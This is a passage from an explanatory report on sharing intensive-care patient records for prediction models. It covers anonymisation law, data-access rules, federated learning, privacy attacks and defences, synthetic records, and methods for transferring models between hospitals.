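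The European Commission put its own reading of the ruling into a proposed law, but the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in February 2026 after the EU's privacy regulators objected (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*).

Under the relative approach, a coded table could be personal data for the hospital that holds the key and anonymous for a university that has no realistic way to get the key. This should make it easier for a hospital to share records with a chosen partner. It would probably help less with public datasets, because hundreds of people can obtain them and the hospital would have to consider whether any of them could identify patients.

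### Can a trained model reveal its patients?

Some hospitals would rather share a model than the records behind it, but a model can also contain information about individuals. Suppose a decision tree for predicting death has a branch for patients over 90 with a rare blood disease, and only one patient in the training data fits that description. If the tree gives that branch a risk of 100%, anyone who knows that this patient was in the data can tell that she died. Developers can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of patients in every branch.

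A model that has memorised its training patients can also indirectly reveal who they were. It predicts their outcomes better than those of new patients, so someone who already has a person's measurements might be able to tell from the predictions whether that person was in the training data. If the model was trained at one ICU, this would show that the person had been a patient there.

The danger that a model memorises patients' records should grow with the model's size relative to its data. A logistic regression with 14 inputs stores what it learned from thousands of patients in 15 numbers, so it can hardly contain anyone's record. The networks that Burkhart and colleagues trained have 76.9 million, or about 3,200 for every MIMIC patient in the training set. These networks learn to predict the next event in a patient's stay, such as a test or a transfer, so one that had memorised an unusual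 patient could in principle reproduce her sequence of events. The sequence would be imprecise, because the researchers had grouped each measurement into ten bands. The only way to find out whether a network has memorised patients is to attack it, since having room to do so doesn't prove that it has.

Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only under the same agreement as the records. This seems sensible for large networks but excessive for a short risk formula. Restricting the formula could also slow external validation, since other hospitals need it to run their tests.

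### What a researcher has to do to get the data

For most researchers, following these rules means applying for access. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes two checks. Staff verify the applicant's identity, sometimes by writing to a referee, and the applicant submits proof that they have taken a free online course on research with human data. Approval typically takes one to two weeks but can take longer. Everyone needs their own approval, so a professor can't share MIMIC with a class or even with a colleague on the same project. Researchers may not publish a patient's note or X-ray in a paper without that patient's explicit consent.

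The applicant also signs an agreement. PhysioNet (2026) requires users to keep the records secure, use them only for lawful scientific research, report any identifying detail they find and publish the code behind their papers. Published code helps other researchers check results. Users must also promise not to identify any patient or institution, which makes it harder to study why models fail. When a model does badly at one eICU hospital, the researcher knows that hospital only by a number and can't ask its staff how they decide when to measure lactate.

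For HiRID and SICdb, applicants must also submit a specific research question for the hospital's team to approve. AmsterdamUMCdb requires the signature of a practising intensive-care doctor, so computer scientists have to find one before they can apply. The Amsterdam data count as anonymous, so *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure*, which used them, did not need ethical approval.

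Review of requests by the data's owner seems to stop few projects. De Kok and colleagues report that HM Hospitales, a Spanish hospital group that released records of COVID-19 patients, approved 95% of about 180 requests. Some people may not have applied because they expected a refusal, so the approval rate doesn't show how many projects the review discouraged.

The agreements also limit the use of online language models, because sending a record to a company's server counts as sharing it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and suggested a Microsoft service that let users opt out of human review. The current rules, in PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommend running models on the researcher's own computers. Researchers who use an online service must make sure that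 the company doesn't store the data, train on it or let employees read it. If this is unclear, they should not use the service.

PhysioNet can't check what outside companies do, and it warns that even services advertising "zero data retention" may log or cache data. Compliance therefore depends on thousands of researchers checking settings and policies that can change without notice. The rules also make it easier to test a model that researchers can download than one that runs only on its maker's servers.

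### Who may receive American records

US law now limits who abroad can receive American health records, even de-identified ones. A February 2024 executive order told the Attorney General to restrict foreign access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data. The resulting rule, DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, even if the data are de-identified, so it can cover a dataset the size of MIMIC or eICU.

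The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, with full enforcement from 8 July. A week later, PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced the blocks on users in China, Russia and four other countries. PhysioNet applies them by internet address and affiliation. It also excludes "covered persons", a legal category for people and organisations connected to those countries, so moving abroad doesn't necessarily restore a researcher's access.

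The National Institutes of Health took a similar step on 4 April 2025, barring institutions in the same countries from its own controlled-access databases and ending projects already under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. Both measures address national security rather than patient privacy, so they would remain even if the records were better de-identified. Researchers in China can no longer check results obtained on the blocked datasets, but they can still apply for AmsterdamUMCdb, which is in a Dutch archive.

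### Europe's plan to open more records

The EU is moving towards more reuse of health records, at least within its borders. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* describes a law intended partly to make these records available for research, innovation and policy. *EHDS 2027* (noze, 2026) explains that each country is setting up a health data access body, which will issue permits to researchers. Researchers can then apply to it instead of persuading each hospital separately, and will normally analyse the records in a secure computing environment without downloading them.

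The law does not help researchers yet. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, but the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. According to Sidley, most of the provisions on reuse apply from March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical-trial data from March 2031. Until the provisions covering ICU records apply, access to those records in Europe depends on each hospital's willingness to share them.

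Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* puts the share of health data reused for research, regulation or public health at under 3%. This figure is rough because it depends on what counts as health data and as reuse. Permits will not fix mismatched units and definitions, so researchers will still have to harmonise the records.

### Cost, competition and embarrassment

Publishing a dataset takes less work than one might expect. The teams behind AmsterdamUMCdb and two Spanish COVID-19 datasets each estimated four months of one person's full-time work, and HiRID's team estimated eight. But de Kok and colleagues interviewed only teams that had succeeded in publishing a dataset, and those teams reported working many hours outside office time. The work also needs doctors, engineers and lawyers, whom a small hospital may not be able to spare. None of the four datasets earns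 money, and grants paid for most of the work.

Public hospital records are old partly because updating them takes extra work. The hospital has to rebuild the dataset whenever it wants to add a new kind of measurement, because nobody can link an anonymous record back to its patient. The first version of AmsterdamUMCdb has no patients after 2016. The new version has 78,000 admissions up to 2023, and Elbers expected its final release in 2026.

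Elbers, an intensive-care doctor who leads the Amsterdam project, suspects that some motives are less respectable. He suggests that researchers treat records as their property in order to stay ahead in their field. Hospitals, in his view, may see them as a source of revenue or prestige, or fear that outsiders will find "suboptimal practice". He poses most of these as questions and offers no survey to back them up, but they are plausible. A public dataset lets anyone compare a hospital's death rates or antibiotic delays with another's. Records also have commercial value, as Pacmed's tool shows, since the company built it on Amsterdam data. (Elbers lists Pacmed among his own disclosures.)

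A hospital system can publish some records and keep others private. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago supplied the public NWICU dataset, which covers only 2020 to 2022. Burkhart and colleagues, some of whom work at Northwestern, used private records of about 66,000 of the system's hospital admissions from 2018 to 2024. These records include real admission times, which allow a test in calendar order.

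A cautious hospital lawyer also has little reason to approve a release, even when the risk of someone identifying a patient is small. The hospital that published the data would take the blame if that happened, while any benefit from a better model would be shared by patients everywhere.

### Would patients agree?

Asking every patient for permission would respect their wishes most directly, but it works badly in intensive care. Many patients are unconscious, many die, and others are hard to trace years later. The patients who can answer also differ from the rest. Suppose an ICU treats 1,000 patients and 120 die. If 70% of survivors agree to share their records but 30% of the families of those who died do, the dataset contains 616 survivors and 36 deaths. Its death rate is 5.5% instead of 12%, and a model trained on it would underestimate the risk of death by about half.

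Most teams therefore share records without individual consent. For HiRID, Faltys and colleagues write that the ethics board waived consent, whereas de Kok and colleagues list the dataset as having consent because patients or their representatives could refuse. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the option to refuse is a weaker safeguard than being asked, especially for someone who was on a ventilator at the time.

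Johnson and colleagues cite studies in which almost all patients supported using de-identified records to improve care. Those patients may still object to some uses, such as building a commercial product. De Kok and colleagues stress that hospitals must tell patients that others may reuse their data. The Amsterdam team consulted patient organisations and announced the release of its data in the press. These steps probably build more trust than a line in a privacy statement that few patients will read.

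### The case for more sharing, and the case for caution

Those who have released data tend to argue that sharing it is a duty. Elbers points out that intensive-care doctors learn from every patient they treat, and sums up his position as "Healthcare Solidarity = Data Solidarity". Patients today benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients, so on this view their records should help later ones. The Amsterdam project's ethics review reached a similar conclusion from the duty of easy rescue, the principle that people ought to help others when the burden on themselves is small and the benefit large.

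The argument depends on both the risk to patients and the benefit of sharing. The risk looks small if the Amsterdam estimates are roughly right. The benefit is less certain, because few research models are ever used in patient care. But shared records also let researchers identify models that don't work, and that benefit is better documented, since most external validations have used MIMIC or eICU.

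De Kok and colleagues also raise fairness. Because developers train models on records from a few countries, the models may serve patients elsewhere badly, and Europeans are underrepresented in open data. They also argue that thieves have little reason to steal open data, because nobody can sell what others get for free. This is true of criminals who sell records in bulk, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to identify a patient for other reasons, such as the rogue researcher whom the Amsterdam team considered the greatest danger.

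De Kok and colleagues want more sharing, but they recommend that hospitals keep records in the cloud where possible and let researchers analyse them there without downloading them. The hospital could then monitor what users do and stop anyone who tries to identify patients. It could also keep the link to the original records, which makes updates easier. But such systems are harder to build and less convenient to use.

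Burkhart and colleagues study federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without moving patient records. They say hospitals may refuse to pool records at all because health-data breaches are becoming larger and more common. This concern is reasonable, but it applies mostly to records with names attached. A breach of a hospital's own system does far more harm than a leak of a dataset from which the hospital has already removed names and dates.

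Keeping some records private also has a scientific advantage, because researchers can't tune their models to records they have never seen. Since 2022, the MIMIC team has withheld the records of 15,748 patients from its releases to serve as a test set. A hospital that publishes no records could offer a similar test by running other people's models on its records and reporting the results.

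## Can hospitals train and test models without sharing records?

A developer can test a model on private records by sending the model to the hospital that holds them. The hospital runs the model on those records and returns only summary results, such as the AUROC. Researchers call this federated validation. Federated learning applies the same idea to training, but it takes more work because the hospitals have to exchange results many times.

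### Sending a finished model to each hospital

A program that tests a model has to find measurements such as creatinine or blood pressure in records that its programmer will never see. American intensive-care doctors and data scientists began to design the Common Longitudinal ICU data Format (CLIF) in 2023 to make this possible. Each hospital converts its own records to the same tables and names, so the same program can run at all of them.

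In *A common longitudinal intensive care unit data format (CLIF)*, Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2025) tested a model across hospitals without sharing patient records. Their study covered 111,440 ICU admissions at 39 hospitals in nine US health systems. They trained the model at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 24 hours in the ICU. Each system then tested it on its own patients from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and the model performed worse elsewhere than at Rush, even though all the systems used the same data format.

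The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, ranged from 0.06 to 0.10. It is a poor measure of calibration here, as in the Berlin sepsis study, because it depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

The CLIF Consortium now has 17 member institutions and 62 member hospitals, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, only 10 sites contribute data. Developers can test their programs on PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-Ext-CLIF* (2026), a copy of the Boston records in the CLIF format, before sending them to hospitals.

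Federated validation can also reach countries that the public datasets leave out. For *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* (2026), Tracy, Fazla and colleagues sent programs and instructions to intensive-care registries, which collect data from many ICUs. The programs calculated a simple score that predicts death from seven facts, such as age, blood pressure and breathing support. The team approached 40 registries, and 12 completed the study. Seven of those 12 systematically recorded deaths in hospital, covering 447,350 admissions.

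| Registry | Share of patients admitted after planned surgery | AUROC | Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia and New Zealand | 38% | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Netherlands | 35% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Finland | 26% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Uruguay | 20% | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Brazil | 18% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| India | 15% | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Nepal | 15% | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The score ranked patients acceptably everywhere except India, but it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in the first three registries. Planned surgery may be one reason, since researchers developed the score for acutely ill patients. But those three registries cover the richest countries in the table, so better-equipped hospitals could also explain the gap. A researcher who held all the records could start to separate the two explanations in an afternoon, whereas in a federated study every registry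 has to run another program for each new question.

### How federated averaging works

The standard way to train a model across hospitals is federated averaging. In each round of training, a central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records for a short time and sends back the parameters, which are the numbers the model has learned. The server averages them to produce the starting model for the next round.

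Hospitals with more patients count for more in the average. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, give the formula as

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

where wₖ(t+1) stands for the parameters that hospital k returns in round t, nₖ for its number of training records, and n for the total across all hospitals.

Burkhart and colleagues used this method with 22,000 hospitalisations from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Weighted by size, the sites contribute about 18%, 54% and 28% of the average. If a parameter is 0.4 at Chicago, 0.6 at Northwestern and 0.7 in Boston after one round, its new value is 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.54 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.7, or about 0.59, and all three sites start the next round from there.

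If hospitals train for too long between averaging rounds, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging several good models can produce a poor one. The mean AUROC was 0.767 when the three sites averaged only once, at the end of training, 0.779 with five rounds, and 0.781 with 10 or 50. The sites therefore need to exchange parameters only a few times, which is encouraging for hospitals with limited technical staff.

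### What three health systems gained

Burkhart and colleagues tested 12 prediction tasks. In each, the model used data from the first 24 hours of a patient's hospital stay to predict whether an outcome that had not yet occurred would occur later. The outcomes included death, the use of a ventilator, dialysis or vasopressors, and abnormal results such as very high potassium.

The main model was the generative event model described earlier, which learns to predict the next event in a patient's stay. The researchers fed its internal summary of the first 24 hours into a logistic regression to estimate the risk of each outcome. They compared this model with an ordinary logistic regression and with LightGBM, a popular program that builds many small decision trees. The table gives average AUROCs over the 12 tasks.

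| Model | Trained and tested at the same site | Moved to another site | Loss | Trained on all three sites' pooled records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.795 |
| Event model, one pass over the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.800 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.816 |

The event model's performance fell about a third as much as LightGBM's at a new hospital, but this comparison may favor the event model. The paper's description suggests that the researchers fitted its final logistic regressions on training patients from the hospital where they tested it. If so, the event model was partly fitted on thousands of local patients with known outcomes, while LightGBM was used unchanged. A hospital with few records couldn't provide that much data to fit a new model.

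Pooling the records helped surprisingly little. The best event model's score rose from 0.810 to 0.816, which means it ranked six more of every 1,000 pairs of patients correctly. Federated training has to match pooled training without moving the records. The researchers compared the two using the one-pass model.

| Test site | Trained on local records only | Federated, 10 rounds | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
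| University of Chicago | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Boston | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

In the study by Burkhart and colleagues, pooled training raised the AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.020 over local training, and federated averaging lost all of that gain. A variant that carries some of each round's change over into the next did slightly better, but it did not beat local training by more than 0.001 at any site. They conclude that federation preserves most of the performance of pooled training, which is true of the AUROC as a whole but not of the gain over local training.

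They conclude more broadly that the main obstacle is transfer, meaning making one hospital's records useful for predictions at another, and that federation is secondary. The results for the five-pass model support this. Federated training is unlikely to beat pooled training, so even a perfect federated method would have added only about 0.006 for these three sites. However, all three already had large training sets, and three sites are few for a federation.

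A hospital with few records has more to gain from a federated model. The researchers trained local models on samples of different sizes and compared them with a federated model trained at the other two sites. The federated model was generally better when the local sample was small. Local models became competitive at roughly 3,000 training examples, although the number varied by site and measure. An ICU with 500 suitable admissions a year would need six years to collect that many, so it could start with the federated model and switch to a local one later.

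### Results from other federations

Tertulino and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict in-hospital death, using data from 49 eICU hospitals, and found that federated training could match pooled training. A version of federated averaging that corrects for drift reached an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.818 for pooled training and 0.813 for plain federated averaging. The test patients came from the same 49 hospitals, so the study doesn't show how well the model would work at a new one.

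The choice of averaging method mattered little in that study, where the best and worst of seven methods differed by 0.009. One of the seven, FedAdam, had lowered the performance of Burkhart and colleagues' models by 0.13 to 0.17. Tertulino and colleagues tuned each method's settings first, which may explain the difference. In a separate test on MIMIC-IV, they showed that adding counts of diagnosis and procedure codes assigned after discharge raised the AUROC from 0.888 to 0.925. A careless choice of inputs can thus have a larger effect than the choice of averaging method had in their study.

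The team also checked calibration, which none of the nine earlier studies in their comparison had reported. Only about 10% of the eICU patients died, but the predicted risks were off by 27 percentage points on average. The error came from a common training method that gives extra weight to deaths because they are rare. Recalibration reduced it to under one percentage point. The team fitted that correction on patients pooled from all the hospitals, so a real federation would need another way to do it.

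Results are more mixed when the records come from different countries. In *Predicting blood transfusion after ICU admission in five databases*, Schwinn, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a patient would need a transfusion. They used eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb and private records from Augsburg in Germany, and fixed the share of patients who needed a transfusion at 20% in every dataset. When they tested models on a dataset left out of training, the average AUPRC was 0.74 for both pooled and federated training, compared with 0.66 for models trained on a single dataset. But on HiRID patients, the federated model scored 0.63, while a model trained only on HiRID scored 0.78.

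The federated models' Brier scores were 0.28 to 0.29. Without recalibration, their predicted risks were less accurate than giving every patient a risk of 20%, which would have scored 0.16. This may be partly because Schwinn and colleagues used decision trees. Two hospitals' trees can split patients on different measurements, so their parameters don't match up for averaging as those of two neural networks with the same structure do.

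*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) studied routine blood counts from 25 centres. It reports that 24 of them improved with a federated method that adapts the model to each site, and that centres that did worse alone tended to gain more.

### What the parameters can reveal

Federated learning keeps the records in the hospital, but the numbers that leave it can still contain information about patients. Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression on one patient and shares the gradient, which determines how much each parameter changes. The gradient for each input is the prediction error multiplied by the patient's value, and the gradient for the model's constant term is the error alone. If the model predicted a 20% risk of death and the patient died, the constant term's gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If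 the gradient for creatinine is −2.48, anyone who sees both numbers can calculate that the patient's creatinine was −2.48 / −0.8 = 3.1 mg/dL. The same division recovers every other input.

Real updates combine many patients and many training steps, which makes such an attack far harder. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies image models, where the attacks have worked most convincingly, and leaves open whether its findings apply to other data. Having more partners doesn't protect a hospital by itself. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) describes an attack on clinical text in which the amount recovered from one site's update does not depend on how many other sites take part.

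Secure aggregation deals with this by hiding each hospital's update from the server. Suppose three hospitals want to add the values 5, 8 and 2. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 15, and the second and third on 70, the hospitals send 5 + 40 + 15 = 60, 8 − 40 + 70 = 38 and 2 − 15 − 70 = −83. The server can't work out any hospital's value, but the three numbers still add up to 15. With only two hospitals, the method gives little protection, because each can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's. Hospitals can also compute directly on encrypted numbers, but this can slow training about fifteenfold, according to the review *Putting the I in AML*.

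Secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from revealing who was in the training data. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that average scores can severely understate the risk to individuals from attacks that extract this information from medical models, and that larger models expose more patients. Patients from under-represented groups, such as those with rare diseases, were at greater risk.

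Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single patient from the model. During training, the developers cap each patient's influence on the parameters and add random noise. In its basic form, the guarantee is that for any set of possible models S,

P(model in S, with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the patient)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. With ε = 0.1, including a patient changes these probabilities by at most about 11%. With ε = 5, it can change them by a factor of 148, which is a weak promise.

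Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the model less accurate. In a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2026), Georg Kaissis, one of Knolle's co-authors, calls differential privacy an effective safeguard that does not affect the model's calculations. Tertulino and colleagues review earlier hospital studies with less reassuring results. One, with 314 hospitals, found a moderate loss of accuracy. Another, with 31 eICU hospitals, found that strong privacy guarantees were harder to achieve in federated training than in pooled training.

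### The work that remains at each hospital

Every hospital in a federation still has to harmonise its own records. Mistakes are harder to find than in pooled data because nobody can compare two hospitals' records side by side. If one site enters creatinine in the wrong units, the only sign on the server is slightly odd model parameters. Burkhart and colleagues avoided much of this trouble because experts had already converted all three sites' records to CLIF.

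They had also gathered the records in one place for the experiment, and Tertulino's team simulated its 49 hospitals on a single computer. Such setups are typical of the field. Schwinn and colleagues cite a review of 612 studies, of which 5.2% involved real-life use. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a 2026 review, puts the share with real clinical deployment at 13%.

In a real network, each round of training has to wait for the slowest hospital. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, another 2026 review, describes a study of melanoma images in which the network took considerable effort to set up and the training took several days to run. The partners also have to decide who may start training, approve an update or respond to a security problem.

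*Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes three years of building a health-data network with nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The difficulties included coordinating the partners, who interpreted privacy and risk differently. Keeping records on site therefore doesn't settle the legal questions, though attitudes may be softening. Swedish regulators, for example, increasingly see federated learning as a way to share data responsibly if the partners assess its specific risks.

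### Synthetic records

A hospital could instead train a model to generate artificial patient records and publish those. Many recent generators work like language models, producing each record as a sequence of events, one at a time. Researchers usually test whether the synthetic records are useful by training a prediction model on them and testing it on real ones.

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares three generators on MIMIC-IV and on AI-READI, a smaller diabetes dataset. It also tests privacy with an attack designed to detect whether a real person was in the generator's training data. An AUROC near 0.5 is ideal for this attack.

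| Generator | AUROC on real patients, MIMIC-IV | AUROC on real patients, AI-READI | Attack AUROC, AI-READI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHRDiff | 0.906 | 0.871 | 0.601 |
| RLSyn | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.544 |
| EMR-WGAN | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.501 |

The attack did no better than chance against any of the three generators on MIMIC-IV, but on the smaller dataset only the least useful generator fully resisted it. A large source population probably makes it easier to have both privacy and accuracy. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, models trained only on synthetic records of Spanish patients predicted chronic kidney disease about as well as models trained on real records, but separate checks for men and women revealed inconsistencies that the standard measures had missed.

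Some methods start from part of a real patient's record and fill in the rest. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that the attack AUROC rose from 0.516 to 0.598 as the average share of real information supplied increased from 20% to 50%, while usefulness did not improve steadily. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original code of PromptEHR, a well-known generator, copied half of a real patient's diagnosis codes into the synthetic record.

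Jiang and colleagues tested five synthetic-data generators on the full list of 6,955 diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, and all five did much worse on the rarest codes. Researchers often merge the codes into 1,071 broader categories, which hides this weakness because diabetes with kidney damage and diabetes without complications become the same diagnosis. Synthetic data is therefore least reliable for unusual patients, who are also the patients on whom a model from another hospital is most likely to need testing.

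Average attack scores can also look safe when a few patients are exposed. If an attacker could identify 10 of 10,000 training patients with certainty and had to guess about the rest, the attack AUROC would be 0.5005, when guessing alone gives 0.5. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) proposes a check for each patient. Before training, the developers add a random label, A or B, to the end of every record. Nothing in a patient's medical history predicts the label, so a generator that consistently gives the right label with high confidence must have memorised training records.

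To see whether the check works, Stibbe and colleagues overtrained a generator on 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients. The average score was 0.969 for training patients and −0.002 for others, where 0 means no preference and 1 means certainty about the correct label. Given enough of a training patient's record, the generator also reproduced the next 100 entries almost perfectly. This test shows that the check can detect memorisation, but it did not measure how much a normally trained generator memorises.

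Synthetic records also reflect the practices of the original hospital, including which patients get a lactate test, and the generator adds errors. If a model fails on them, the cause may be the model or the generator. They are more useful for preparation than for testing, and *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* describes preparation as one of the slowest parts of building a model. A developer can write and debug a program on synthetic records, then send it to the hospital to run on the real ones.

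## Does training on more hospitals, or adding local data, close the gap?

A model trained at several hospitals should rely less on the practices of any one of them, such as when its doctors order a lactate test. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*. They used neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis in 334,812 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb.

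Models tested on the dataset that supplied their training patients had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. The AUROC fell by as much as 0.200 when the researchers tested a model on another dataset. A model trained on several datasets at once did roughly as well on a new one as the best model trained on a single dataset. Pooling is useful because a hospital that imports a single-dataset model can't know beforehand which one suits its patients, and a pooled model gives it about the same result as the best choice.

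A gap remains, though. An earlier version of the study, *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), gives separate results for each dataset. The table covers the datasets with the highest and lowest local AUROC for each outcome.

| Outcome and test dataset | Trained on the other three datasets | Trained on the test dataset | Gap |
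| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.028 |
| Death, HiRID | 0.791 | 0.842 | 0.051 |
| Kidney injury, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.029 |
| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.143 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.030 |

Most of the gaps are close to 0.03, though they are approximate because the local figures in the paper's abstract differ from the ones used here by up to 0.02. The exception is kidney injury in Bern, the source of HiRID, where a model trained on three datasets together performed poorly. Yet the Boston kidney model that Burger and colleagues tested in 2024 scored 0.93 on HiRID, only 0.01 below a local one. Their model used decision trees to predict kidney failure within 48 hours, while the neural networks here predicted any stage of kidney injury within six hours. How well a model transfers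 between the same two hospitals can therefore depend on the outcome and the algorithm.

Pooled models also often overestimated risk. In Amsterdam, 18.6% of stays involved kidney injury, compared with 37% in the other three datasets combined. A model that carries the higher frequency over to Amsterdam will predict about twice as many cases as occur, even if it ranks patients well. Recalibration can fix this, but it needs local data.

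### Training methods designed for new hospitals

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training patients, wherever they come from. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared it with five methods designed to make a model rely on patterns common to all the training datasets. One, VREx, penalises large differences in the model's error between datasets. Another, GroupDRO, gives extra weight to the dataset on which the model performs worst. A third, CORAL, trains the network to represent patients from different datasets in similar ways.

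None of the five methods was consistently better than ordinary training. GroupDRO was the safest, since it was never significantly worse, but it was significantly better in only two of 12 comparisons. VREx produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, but on eICU it lowered the AUROC for the same outcome from 0.804 to 0.656. A hospital with no labelled patients of its own couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

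One possible reason for the failure is that three training datasets offer only three examples of how hospitals differ, too few for a method to easily learn which patterns are stable. The researchers expected that more datasets might help these methods, but noted that more datasets also help ordinary training.

Rockenschaub and colleagues base their second point partly on eICU. Two earlier research groups had looked for a loss of accuracy when models moved between parts of that dataset, one by training on some US regions and testing on another, but ordinary models already transferred well. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with 208 hospitals in the data, almost every test hospital resembles at least one training hospital. This is plausible and fits Pike's finding that models trained on eICU made better use of measurement timing than models trained only in Boston. But the eICU hospitals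 also share a telehealth service and a data format, so they may have been unusually similar to begin with.

### The part of the error that more hospitals cannot remove

Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, give a simple account of what extra hospitals can and can't do. They consider a model that predicts a number, such as length of stay, for patients at a hospital that supplied no data. Its average squared error has three parts:

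error = uncertainty in the model's weights + variation between hospitals + variation between patients

More training data reduces only the first part. The second arises because patients at the new hospital may stay longer or shorter than the model predicts, due to factors missing from its data. The third is the variation that would remain even if the model were correct for that hospital.

In one of their simulations, the variation between hospitals was 4 and the variation between patients was 1, so no model could get its error below 5 without local information. With 200 training patients, the error was 5.90 when the patients came from five hospitals and 5.21 when they came from 40. Using more hospitals therefore removed about three-quarters of the error above 5. But 4 of the remaining 5.21 came from not knowing the new hospital's average. About 40 local patients would be enough to estimate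 that average well, which would reduce the error to little more than 1.

The simulated hospitals differ more than real ones do, and only in their averages, which is the easiest kind of difference to correct. The simulation still shows why pooled training and local data can't replace each other. Pooling improves the model's estimate of what hospitals have in common, while local data show how one hospital differs from the rest.

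Zhang and colleagues mainly propose a mixed model, which gives each training hospital its own baseline and estimates weights shared by all hospitals. At a new hospital it uses only the shared weights. This reduced the error by about 12% with 50 training patients at ten hospitals, and by less with more data. It also predicted length of stay better than an ordinary linear model at the eICU hospitals with the most unusual averages. With tens of thousands of ICU patients the advantage is probably small, but the method takes almost no extra effort. A review they cite found that 39 of 50 multi-hospital studies of heart-disease risk ignored which hospital each patient came from.

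### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues had more success when they applied a method called anchor regression to about 400,000 patients from nine datasets. The method tries to avoid models whose predictions are too high on average in one dataset and too low in another. A model that relies heavily on vasopressor use, for example, will make such errors if some hospitals give these drugs more freely than others. These errors show that the link between drug and outcome differs between the hospitals, even if nobody knows what the difference is.

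In its linear form, the method chooses the weights β that minimise

Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) · (1/nₑ) · (Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ))² ]

In this formula, e is a dataset, nₑ is its number of samples, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outcome of sample i. The first term is the usual sum of squared errors. The second adds up the errors within each dataset before squaring them, so errors in opposite directions cancel and only a consistent bias counts. γ sets the strength of this penalty, and at γ = 1 the second term disappears and the method is ordinary regression.

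Suppose two models each make predictions for 100 patients in each of two datasets.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of squared errors | 100 | 106 |
| Average error in the two datasets | +0.3 and −0.3 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Penalty at γ = 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Total at γ = 1 | 100 | 106 |
| Total at γ = 2 | 118 | 108 |

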